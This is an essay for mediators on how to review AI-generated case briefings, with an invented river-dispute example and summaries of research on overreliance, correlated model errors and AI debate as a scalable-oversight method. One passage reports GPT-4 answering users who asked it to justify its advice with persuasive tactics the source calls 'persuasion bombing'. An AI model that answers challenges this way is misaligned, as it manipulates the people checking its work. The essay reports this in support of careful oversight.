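The Singapore Mediation Centre's guide comes closest to explaining how to review AI output. Its model prompt for a chronology has the software name the document behind each event and mark where the parties disagree. Its prompt for opening statements has the software attribute each claim to the party who made it, which should make the builder's accusation less likely to be presented as fact. The guide advises mediators to confirm important points with the parties, their lawyers or the documents, and to verify every clause of a draft settlement. It also recommends keeping a record of significant prompts, which would help someone trace an error later. Microsoft shares the copyright and has an interest in the guide's generally positive view of AI,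 but these checks would be sensible with any company's product.

Most of them help only with errors in what the text says. Slaw does address omissions, by telling mediators to compare a summary with the original material and confirm that nothing important is missing. Doing this properly means reading the file, which takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

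## How to review an AI-generated analysis before relying on it

A mediator who can't reread the whole file has to choose what to read and when. With the six steps below, she reads where an error is most likely to show or would do the most harm. The evidence for them comes from experiments on single steps, nearly all outside mediation, so the full sequence is reasonable but unproven.

1. Read the core documents and list the issues and interests before opening the AI output.
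2. Split the output into single claims and tie each one to a passage in the file.
3. Check the claims that could do the most harm first, wherever they are on the page.
4. Look for what is missing.
5. Swap the parties' names or reverse the order of the documents, run the software again and compare the wording.
6. Record what changed and why.

An invented example shows what each step can find. Two districts share a river, Velm upstream and Sarro downstream. Their militias stopped fighting a year ago, and a mediator is preparing the first talks about water. Her file runs to 140 pages and contains a 2011 water agreement, letters from both districts, flow records and the minutes of a joint committee. The software turns it into a two-page briefing with about 40 factual claims, and the briefing has three faults:

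- It cites "Article 9" of the agreement, which supposedly lets Velm cut the flow by 30% in a drought. The agreement ends at Article 8.
- It leaves out a committee meeting at which a delegate from Sarro reported that the local clinic's water intake runs dry when the river is low.
- It contains the sentence "Velm said it had closed the gates for repairs, while Sarro alleged that its harvest had failed." Neither district has offered proof.

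### Why a warning is not enough

The easiest safeguard to add would be a line at the top of the briefing warning that AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the study in which most participants noticed that the AI was making errors. Participants judged whether each of 60 images had more dark or more light cells. The AI gave wrong advice on ten images, all with the same fairly even mix of colours.

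| Experiment | Message before the task | Share of those ten images that participants got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None about accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | No warning | about 30% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can be wrong or biased | about 17% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% |
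| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users about the risk of error instead of focusing on accuracy. In the first experiment, participants told that the AI was "20% wrong" followed its bad advice less than those told it was "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly only from participants given no information, and only in the second half of the images with AI advice. Participants given no information followed the bad advice the most, even though they guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess.

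The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third, which repeated the test with new people. Even with the warning, people who saw the AI's advice made eight times as many errors on those images as people who worked alone. The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group's error rate fell to 15% and no longer differed significantly from that of people who had never had AI advice. The unwarned group's rate was still significantly higher, at 24%.

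A mediation team may as well use warnings, since they are easy to add and didn't make people in the first experiment less accurate on images where the AI was right. Training doesn't reliably prevent overreliance either. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their 20-hour course. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants followed an AI's wrong recommendations even after being told about its limitations and likely sources of error.

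The physicians who saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation did better, probably because they could see which ones needed a second look. General advice to be sceptical doesn't help a reviewer choose among the 40 claims in a briefing. Most AI briefings come without reliable ratings, so the reviewer needs another way to decide which claims to check.

### Read first, then open the briefing

The mediator starts with the water agreement and the latest letter from each district, about 20 pages in all. She then writes down what each side wants, its possible reasons, and which facts they dispute. Her list includes the irrigation schedule, control of the gates, measurement of the flow and "drinking water?" She adds the question mark because Sarro's letter mentions families but doesn't explain where they get their water. If the briefing will contain an estimate, such as a party's chance of winning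 in court, she also writes down her own.

This is a form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think*, using an AI that recommended changes to meal ingredients. Some participants saw its recommendations with explanations. Others had to choose their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or ask to see it. These three designs reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did.

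The experiment by Vicente and Matute indirectly supports answering before seeing the AI's advice. People working alone got 96% of the difficult images right, so the task was well within their ability. The others saw each image and the AI's advice together and never had to commit to an answer of their own. If they had written one down first, many would have noticed that it conflicted with the advice. The experiment did not test whether they would then have trusted their own answer.

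A practical drawback of cognitive forcing is that people dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. An expert quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects that outside high-stakes work, users will abandon systems that require mental effort, no matter how much those systems would improve their decisions.

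The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is towards effortful thinking. Mediators may score high, since their job is to untangle disputes, but that isn't a safe assumption. Those who most dislike writing the list may gain the least from it and be the first to skip it. A mediation centre could ensure the list gets written by releasing the AI briefing only after the mediator has filed it.

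Buçinca and colleagues did their work before ChatGPT existed, and their participants made short decisions that had a correct answer. The evidence on LLMs is less direct. Communications of the ACM describes a Beijing Normal University study of how sceptically 1,000 students treated ChatGPT's answers. The study found that a general willingness to think mattered more than the desire to check the chatbot's claims. This is consistent with the earlier result about who benefits, but it doesn't show that a forcing step improves the review of a long piece of prose.

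The list can also mislead. A mediator who has written "irrigation" at the top may dismiss a correct point in the briefing because it isn't on her list. When the list and the briefing differ, she should open the file and decide based on the documents.

### Split the briefing into claims with sources

Suppose the briefing contains the sentence "Because of the drought, Velm lawfully cut the flow by 30%, which Sarro accepted in May." It makes at least four claims: there was a drought, Velm cut the flow by 30%, the cut was lawful, and Sarro accepted it. Flow records could support the 30% figure but can't show whether Sarro accepted the cut. A reviewer who checks the sentence as a whole may find the 30% in the records and move on without checking the other claims.

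The software can split the analysis into claims if the mediator asks for a table with one claim per row, a page number and the exact words from the file. She then opens the page and reads the paragraph around those words, because even an accurate quotation can mislead out of context. The software may give a page number for the invented "Article 9", but the mediator will find no such article there. She may already have suspected this from reading the agreement, but now she doesn't have to rely on her memory.

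Page numbers help because they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which many researchers blamed on human psychology. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people were weighing the effort of checking against the benefit, and tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI's help.

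Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, because following the explanation was easier than solving the maze. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. A bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. People also gave up money for an AI whose explanations they could follow. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice".

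Vasconcelos gives a less artificial example in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* In an earlier experiment, an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Working through the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so unsurprisingly people simply accepted the AI's answer.

A rough calculation shows how this applies to a briefing. If a check reliably exposes a wrong claim, it is worth making when:

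Chance that the claim is wrong × harm if nobody corrects it > cost of checking it

If a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste a two-hour session, the expected loss is 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes. The mediator should check the claim if she has a page number and can do it in 30 seconds. If she would have to search the file for ten minutes, skipping the check is sensible for that claim alone, but she will probably make the same choice for most of the other 39. Page numbers change this calculation by shortening the checks, while telling her to be more careful does not.

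This is likely to help only to a limited extent, because workers in the emissions experiment missed most errors of understanding even with the source on the same screen. A page number makes it easy to confirm that Velm cut the flow by 30%, but it doesn't help much with checking the word "lawfully", which depends on how several articles of the agreement fit together.

#### Reasons are not sources

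Many AI tools give written reasons for their recommendations, but these may not help a reviewer check the analysis. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw the AI's reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Both AI groups outperformed the people working alone, but seeing the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions.

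A later version of the paper, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The researchers attribute this to fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The evaluators had real proposals in front of them and could have checked, but they relied on the written reasons instead. They rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept.

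*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier write-up of the same experiment, partly conflicts with this finding on overrides. It reported that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's rejections on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when it had given reasons. The size of the AI's influence is also unclear, because the conference paper gives 19% while the working-paper version gives 19 percentage points. A second-hand summary by Okoone, a technology vendor, puts agreement at about 75% with AI advice and 54% without it, which fits percentage points better.

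An AI briefing on a dispute consists largely of this kind of fluent argument, although mediation differs from screening start-up ideas. If the software adds "because Velm depends on the reservoir for its electricity", the mediator has another claim to check but no new evidence.

Asking the LLM whether it is sure doesn't solve the problem either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Over 4,339 prompts, many of the employees asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and it answered with persuasive tactics that the article calls "persuasion bombing". A mediator who doubts what the chatbot says about Article 9 should therefore check the agreement itself, because the chatbot may argue convincingly for a clause that doesn't exist.

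### Check the most harmful claims first

Most people check a document from top to bottom and stop when they run out of time. In a two-page briefing, they could check the districts' populations carefully and never reach the legal rights on the second page. Reviewers can avoid this by taking a few minutes to rank the claims by how much harm an error would cause, then checking them in that order.

The calculation above explains the ranking. If the mediator wrongly tells Sarro's delegation that the agreement allows Velm to cut the flow, the delegation may go home. Suppose that would set the mediation back three eight-hour days. At the same 2% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,440 = 28.8 minutes, which justifies nearly half an hour of checking. A wrong date for a flood in the 1990s might take a minute to correct, which justifies about one second of checking.

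In most disputes, the claims to check first are those the mediator intends to repeat to a party, followed by claims about rights, money, deadlines and admissions. In a divorce, a mediator would check a parent's supposed agreement to move out well before the length of the marriage. A claim from a private meeting needs special care because repeating it to the other side could do harm even if it is accurate.

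Claims that rule something out also belong near the top. In the field experiment, the AI influenced evaluators most when it recommended rejection, and the Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh algorithm than to a generous one. Suppose the briefing contains the line "Joint monitoring of the gates is not viable, because Velm regards it as an infringement of its authority." The mediator might drop the idea and never learn that Velm objected only to monitors from Sarro and would accept university monitors. An option wrongly ruled out may never come up again, whereas the parties can still use the talks to correct a claim that wrongly keeps one open.

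Experiments on rewards give this step mixed support. The bonus in the maze study reduced overreliance, which suggests that people check more when accuracy matters more to them, but the small bonus in the emissions study had no effect. Neither study asked people to rank claims by harm, so the case for this step rests mostly on arithmetic.

### Look for what is missing

The mediator compares her own list with the briefing and finds irrigation, gates and measurement in both, but drinking water only in hers. She searches the file for "clinic", "well" and "drinking", and finds a delegate's report in the committee minutes that the clinic runs out of water. Checking every claim in the briefing would not have revealed this, because none of them mentions it. The talks now concern the survival of patients as well as crops, which may change what each side is willing to offer.

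The list worked here because Sarro's letter contained a hint. To catch omissions she has no reason to suspect, the mediator can write down the title of every document in the file and mark those the briefing cites. If it cites 12 of 19 documents, she can skim the other seven in a few minutes. The software may have left them out because they are irrelevant, or because their wording did not resemble the question. This method still won't show her when the briefing cites a document for one point but omits a more important point on the next page.

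The software can help if the questions are narrow. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest asking an AI agent to show any evidence of coercion between the parties, or of its absence, instead of letting it decide whether a case is safe. In the water dispute, the mediator could take one document at a time and ask for every passage about people who use the river for something other than farming. She can check the passages it lists, and she remains responsible for deciding whether they matter.

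An AI analysis can miss facts that are not in the file. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed a mediator who thought a 30-minute session with a couple had gone quite well. The husband then messaged her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they couldn't continue together. The mediator told the researchers that she would not have noticed otherwise. Neither she nor any software could have found this in the documents. A mediator should also ask what people might be afraid to put in writing, and arrange a private conversation where they can say it.

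These methods are based on how omissions arise, but nobody yet knows how many more omissions reviewers catch with a list or a table of uncited documents.

### Swap the names and run it again

The sentence about the harvest passes every check so far, because Sarro's letter does report a failed harvest and Velm's letter does mention repairs. But "alleged" expresses more doubt than "said", even though the two statements are equally unproven.

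To test for this, the mediator swaps the names Velm and Sarro throughout a copy of the file and runs the same prompt. The upstream district is now called Sarro and the downstream one Velm. Suppose the new briefing reads, "Sarro said it had closed the gates for repairs, while Velm said that its harvest had failed." The facts are the same, but the word "alleged" is gone. The software may be treating a complaint from Sarro with more suspicion than the same complaint from Velm.

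Jensen and colleagues found such differences in foreign-policy advice, so it is reasonable to look for them in a mediation briefing. Their work doesn't show how often the differences will appear there.

One pair of runs proves little, because LLMs vary their wording from run to run. If the software chose "said" or "alleged" at random for this sentence, half of all swapped runs would use "said" anyway. Running each version three times is more informative, because the chance of random wording producing "alleged" in all three original runs and none of the three swapped ones is 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64.

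The mediator can separately test whether the order of the documents affects the briefing. If Velm's letter comes first, the software may base the briefing on Velm's account and fit Sarro's objections around it. She can put Sarro's letter first, without changing the names, and see whether the briefing now opens with the failed harvest. In a commercial case, she could do the same with the two sides' expert reports.

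Names are sometimes hard to swap when the conflict is real. If the parties are Egypt and Ethiopia, for example, a file that places Egypt upstream on the Nile will conflict with the LLM's training data. Neutral labels such as "Party A" and "Party B" work better in such cases, though the model may still identify them. The extra runs should also stay inside the tool that the parties agreed to, since pasting the file into another chatbot could breach confidentiality.

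A larger problem is that the swap can't detect a bias against whichever party complains, regardless of name. If the software had this bias, "alleged" would stay with the downstream district in both versions, and the comparison would show no difference. The mediator can catch this by putting the sentences about each party in two columns and comparing the verbs. This takes five minutes without running anything, and she should do it even if she has no time for the full test.

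### Keep a short record

The mediator's record of the water briefing needs only three lines.

| Change | Source | Reason | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the sentence about Article 9 | 2011 agreement | The agreement has only eight articles | Tying the claim to a passage |
| Added drinking water as an issue | Committee minutes | The briefing left out the clinic | Comparing the briefing with her own list |
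| Changed "alleged" to "said" | Letters from both districts | Neither account is proven | Swapping the names |

If a colleague later opens the original briefing, the record will stop her from reintroducing Article 9. After ten cases, a team can also see which faults its software tends to produce and use the examples as seeded errors when testing its reviewers. The mediator should also note claims she doubted but found correct, because otherwise the record will make the software look worse than it is.

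The form should stay short, because workers in the emissions experiment let more errors through when they had to type in corrections. A mediator who has to write a paragraph to justify each correction may leave an imprecise word like "alleged" unchanged. She should be able to mark a claim "doubtful" without correcting it, and leave it out of the briefing until she has the right answer.

The record also creates a confidentiality risk. Notes on what Velm revealed in private should not be in a file that Sarro's lawyers might see, and the mediator should delete them on the date she promised the parties.

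### Does the review use up the time saved?

One objection is that a mediator who does all this might as well write the briefing herself, and in the water dispute that has some merit. Reading 140 pages at two pages a minute takes 70 minutes, and writing the two-page briefing might take another 90. The table, in which all times are guesses, compares that total of 160 minutes with two versions of the review.

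| Task | Full review | Only the 12 most harmful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Read 20 pages and write the list | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Check claims at 1.5 minutes each | 60 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Look for omissions | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Swap the names and compare | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Keep the record | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 120 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Time saved | 40 minutes | 82 minutes |

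The full review saves only a quarter of the time. But its length depends mainly on the number of claims in the briefing, while reading time depends on the length of the file. Reading the thousand pages of the hotel dispute would take more than eight hours, so even a four-hour review would clearly save time. For a 20-page file in a simple divorce, the mediator should probably skip the software. She can also shorten the review by asking for a briefing that leaves out claims she doesn't need.

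Many mediators hope AI will reduce their workload. One mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues thought automated voicemails and consent forms could "really reduce our caseload". A divorce mediator imagined software running the sessions while she reviewed the transcripts and stepped in only if there was a problem. That is close to the kind of monitoring that people do badly, according to research on complacency.

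Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI agents to create new work for mediators, and they illustrate this with three imagined agents. One would watch a session and privately alert the mediator whenever she departed from her plan. In the school dispute between Central American and Armenian students, it would have flagged the junior mediator's Spanish slang. They argue that the slang built rapport, and that such alerts would force mediators to manage the tool at delicate moments. Another agent would screen couples for signs of partner violence, but it might label a frightened victim unstable and a calm abuser cooperative. The mediator would then have to override it to protect the victim.

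The prediction is plausible for software that interrupts live talks, but it applies less to a briefing the mediator reads the week before, when she can stop and open the file.

Most reviews will find no errors. If each of the 40 claims in a briefing has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of briefings will contain no wrong claims. After several clean reviews, the mediator has good reason to think she is wasting her time. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable, although its rare failures can still be serious. A mediator on a fixed fee has even less incentive, since she earns nothing extra for the time she spends checking. If a mediation centre wants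 the review done, it should count those hours as part of the work.

#### What to cut first

When time is short, the mediator can first drop the repeated runs and compare the verbs by eye. Next she can leave low-harm claims unchecked if she doesn't repeat them to anyone. She can also shorten the record to a few words in the margin. She should drop her own list and the checks on the most harmful claims last, because the list is her main protection against omissions and an error in those claims could end the talks.

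The order changes if she plans to show the briefing to the parties. A slanted verb in her private notes may influence her a little, but in a document both delegations read, it could make them distrust her. She should then keep the name swap and cut background claims from the briefing, so that neither she nor the parties have to check them.

During live talks there may be no time for any of this. If Velm's delegation asks during a coffee break whether the agreement covers droughts, the mediator can have the software find every mention of drought, then read those passages herself. If she can't check the answer before the break ends, she can tell the delegation she will reply tomorrow.

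## Adding a second reviewer, a second model or the parties as a check

Even a mediator who follows every step will miss some errors, so she may want someone else to check the briefing too. A second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose the mediator in the river dispute misses 40% of the errors in her AI briefings, and a colleague who checks them also misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the colleague misses 40% of the errors the mediator missed, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all the errors get past both.

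In practice, an error that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the next. Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if both reviewers always miss the same errors). Then:

Share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap, which equals the correlation times the variance of one reviewer's misses. With m = 0.4 and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of errors. The colleague therefore catches only 30% of the errors that reach him, instead of 60%.

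A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice if their misses are independent of the mediator's. If the mediator misses 40% of errors and the reviewer independently misses 60%, both miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of errors.

All this assumes that the mediator goes back to the file whenever either reviewer objects. If she corrects a claim only when both object, two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), fewer than she would have caught alone. Acting on every objection also means acting on more false alarms. If each reviewer independently doubts 10% of correct claims, at least one of them will doubt 19%. That is tolerable if she responds to a doubt by checking the relevant page, but not if she deletes the claim without looking.

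Reviewers may also relax when they know that someone else is checking. If each starts to miss 60% of the errors, 36% get past both, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Two people who start from the same AI text tend to notice the same things. In a feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper from the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the closer agreement could be chance. But the same thing could happen in the river dispute, where two readers of the briefing might both think about irrigation and gates and overlook the clinic.

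Models share errors because they learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap substantially more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so upgrading both models may make the second less useful as a check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

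*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast, so every model's errors contain the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge.

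The same instructions can also lead different models into the same mistake. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models from three companies statistics that showed a correlation but not a cause. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers when asked to examine the data academically, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for management advice. A mediator who asks two chatbots what to do about Sarro's failed harvest may hear from both that Velm's closed gates caused it, although a drought could also explain it.

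Human reviewers can share a professional culture. Two construction lawyers reading the hotel file would both turn first to the delay clause, and perhaps neither would consider whether the owner wants an apology.

### A second person who has not seen the AI output

Like the mediator, the colleague lists the issues himself before he sees the briefing. In the river dispute, he could spend an hour reading the 120 pages that the mediator skipped and find the report about the clinic in the committee minutes. With a file as long as the hotel's, he might read only the documents that the briefing never cites.

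The second reviewer should write down an assessment before talking to the mediator. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining people's judgments of scientific claims after they had read a debate between two AI models. In the groups that talked, 63.0% of individual answers were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Counting independent votes gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%.

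The plain vote improved accuracy less than it might appear, because individuals in the pooled data were already right about 61% of the time. One reason may be that group members had all started from the same debate text. A colleague who works from the original documents should add more, though this experiment did not test that.

Mediators most often undermine a second reviewer's independence by forwarding the briefing "for context". Hiring someone with the same background as the mediator also weakens the check, so a water engineer or a former local official may be more useful in the river dispute than another mediator. The reviewer must be bound by the same duty of confidentiality as the mediator. A family mediator who works alone may have nobody to ask.

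### A second model, or a model told to criticise

Review by a second model takes minutes instead of hours, and IFIT advises users to consult several models. Research on scientific peer review suggests that pairing a model with a person works better than pairing it with another model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments on 82 papers. The AI reviewers cross-checked thoroughly and raised valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed, but their comments overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' comments did.

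*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) similarly found that people concentrated on broad questions of judgement, while AI listed concrete technical faults. Adding another model helped little. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 0.73 paragraphs per paper that no other model had flagged, while all the models agreed on 9.43.

Disagreement between models is more informative than their majority answer. In the Colombian test, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A mediator who runs two models should therefore check the case file wherever they differ, and treat their agreement as only weak evidence that the answer is right.

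A critic also needs the source material. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI conference in which one model looked for problems in AI-written reviews of papers, and people inspected every review it flagged. The critic never received the papers, so it could flag a rude or incoherent review but could not check whether a plausible criticism was true. Given only the river briefing, such a critic might question the word "alleged", but it couldn't establish that the agreement ends at Article 8. People who read only the flagged passages would leave the rest unchecked.

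The critic's instructions matter as much. Bergen and Kraus's critic module rarely objected until they made it stricter. In Okumura's study, a one-line request to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" added caution to 71% to 100% of the answers that had lacked it. But caution was the right answer in all six scenarios, so a model that adds doubts whenever someone asks would have scored perfectly. The study can't show how often the same request would make a model doubt a sound conclusion.

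### Can AI help people to check its own answers?

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question an LLM answered difficult questions better than people or the LLM alone, which made this kind of check look promising. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the LLM's answer to the rest. This raises the score without catching any of the LLM's errors.

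The pattern is suggestive at most. Harder questions may simply take more messages, and the pattern did not appear in a second task, on reading comprehension.

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own odds, then saw GPT-4's answer and researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

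Participants with the guidance got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 alone had scored 75%, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their written explanations suggest that they treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One person found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. But many were researching questions that were unlikely to help. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Their research did help somewhat, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

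A mediator could make the same mistake with the invented Article 9. She might search the file for "30%", find records of a 30% cut during a drought, and feel surer that the article exists. It helps to decide before searching what would prove the claim wrong, which here would be an agreement with only eight articles. She would also know her field, an advantage most of the participants lacked when checking claims about surgery and Lojban.

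### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. AI safety researchers proposed this method because they hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser.

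The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong half the time, far more often than a mediator would tolerate in a tool. The published breakdown allows a rough correction. Participants were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. At those rates, people using an adviser that was right 70% of the time would be right about 70% of the time themselves (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70), which matches the result for debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any such method had helped human judges more than a leading model free to choose its own answer.

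Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped. They tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser with an assigned side made no significant difference. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Replacing the human judge with a weaker model was unreliable. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

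In a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, which answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others and 75% for the LLM alone, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit from the arguments. An exploratory analysis in a longer version of the paper, also titled *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that the arguments did help when the LLM was wrong. But the participants who read them gave less accurate probabilities overall. Reading both sides seems to have made people follow the LLM less, which helps mainly when there is already a reason to doubt it.

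#### Letting the models settle it

One alternative is adapted from mediation. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models look for the exact point on which they disagree, called the crux, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model, acting as judge, then makes the final choice. On 620 expert-level questions on which the models had disagreed, the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate.

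However, the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. Since the final accuracy was only 62.1%, many of those agreements were wrong. Always using the answer from the better model in each pair would have been 64.6% accurate. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely on AI too much. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than resolution.

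Parties can settle a dispute by agreeing because the decision belongs to them, but agreement between two models does not establish the facts. A mediator can still use the first half of the method by asking both models only to name the crux. For example, the crux of whether Velm's cut was lawful might be whether a clause about "exceptional conditions" covers a drought, and she can read that clause herself.

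Debate is too slow for checking a whole briefing. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, so 40 claims would take more than seven hours. Debate suits one or two questions that could reasonably go either way, such as whether the builder's chance in court is nearer 45% or 75%. It suits established facts poorly because it makes them look like open questions. It also won't reveal the clinic if both models work from the same incomplete selection of documents.

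### Asking each party to correct its own summary

Mediators can ask the parties whether an AI summary of their positions is fair, because the parties are taking part in the talks. A hiring manager who reads an AI summary of an application usually can't check it with the applicant. Mediators already restate what a party has told them and ask whether they have understood correctly, and doing the same with the AI summary takes a few minutes.

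Asking the parties to check the summary works best for catching misstated interests. Suppose the hotel summary reads, "The builder's priority is to recover the full $4 million." The builder replies that he needs $1.5 million before June and can wait for the rest. A second model could not have found this, because it is not in the documents. Parties may proofread poorly, but they did not learn their own interests from the briefing, so they should miss mostly different errors than the mediator does.

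A party who is asked "Is this right?" may simply agree, especially if they are tired, have no lawyer or are reading in a second language. It is better to ask the builder first what he needs most, then show him the summary and ask what is missing or wrong. The mediator used the same forcing step on herself. In the river dispute, she should also ask whom the person answering represents, because a delegate who speaks for Sarro's farmers might approve a summary that never mentions the clinic's patients.

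Parties have little reason to correct a slant in their favour. If an AI summary calls a builder's delay "unavoidable", the builder will probably let it stand. The owner would object, but only if the owner sees the summary. A chronology that both sides are allowed to read can therefore go to both, and each is likely to challenge wording that hurts its case. This check will miss errors that suit both sides or that neither side knows about.

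The mediator can't show either side her notes from the other's private meetings, and even a neutral-looking summary can reveal what was said in them. If the owner's summary suddenly includes "payment before June" as an option, he may guess that the other side raised it in private. When she has the model write a party's summary, she should give it only that party's own statements and the shared documents.

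A party can also use the correction to bargain, so confirmation shows what the party wants the mediator to write down, which is not always what it would accept. The builder might replace "would accept payment in stages" with "insists on immediate payment" an hour after saying the opposite. The mediator should record this as a change of position rather than assume the software was wrong.

### Choosing a check by type of error

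The right check is the one least likely to be affected by whatever probably caused the error. If the software skipped a document, someone should read the file without the software's guidance. If a fact was never in the documents, only a person who knows it can supply it.

| Error | Best second check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact or source | A second model that has the file and must quote the passage behind each claim | The mediator still has to open the page |
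| Omitted document | A second person who has not seen the briefing | Slow for a long file |
| Misstated or missing interest | The party concerned | It may exaggerate or conceal |
| Framing bias | Both parties if both may read the text, otherwise a second person | Slants that suit both sides survive |
| Cultural or political default | A second person who knows the place | That person may favour one side |
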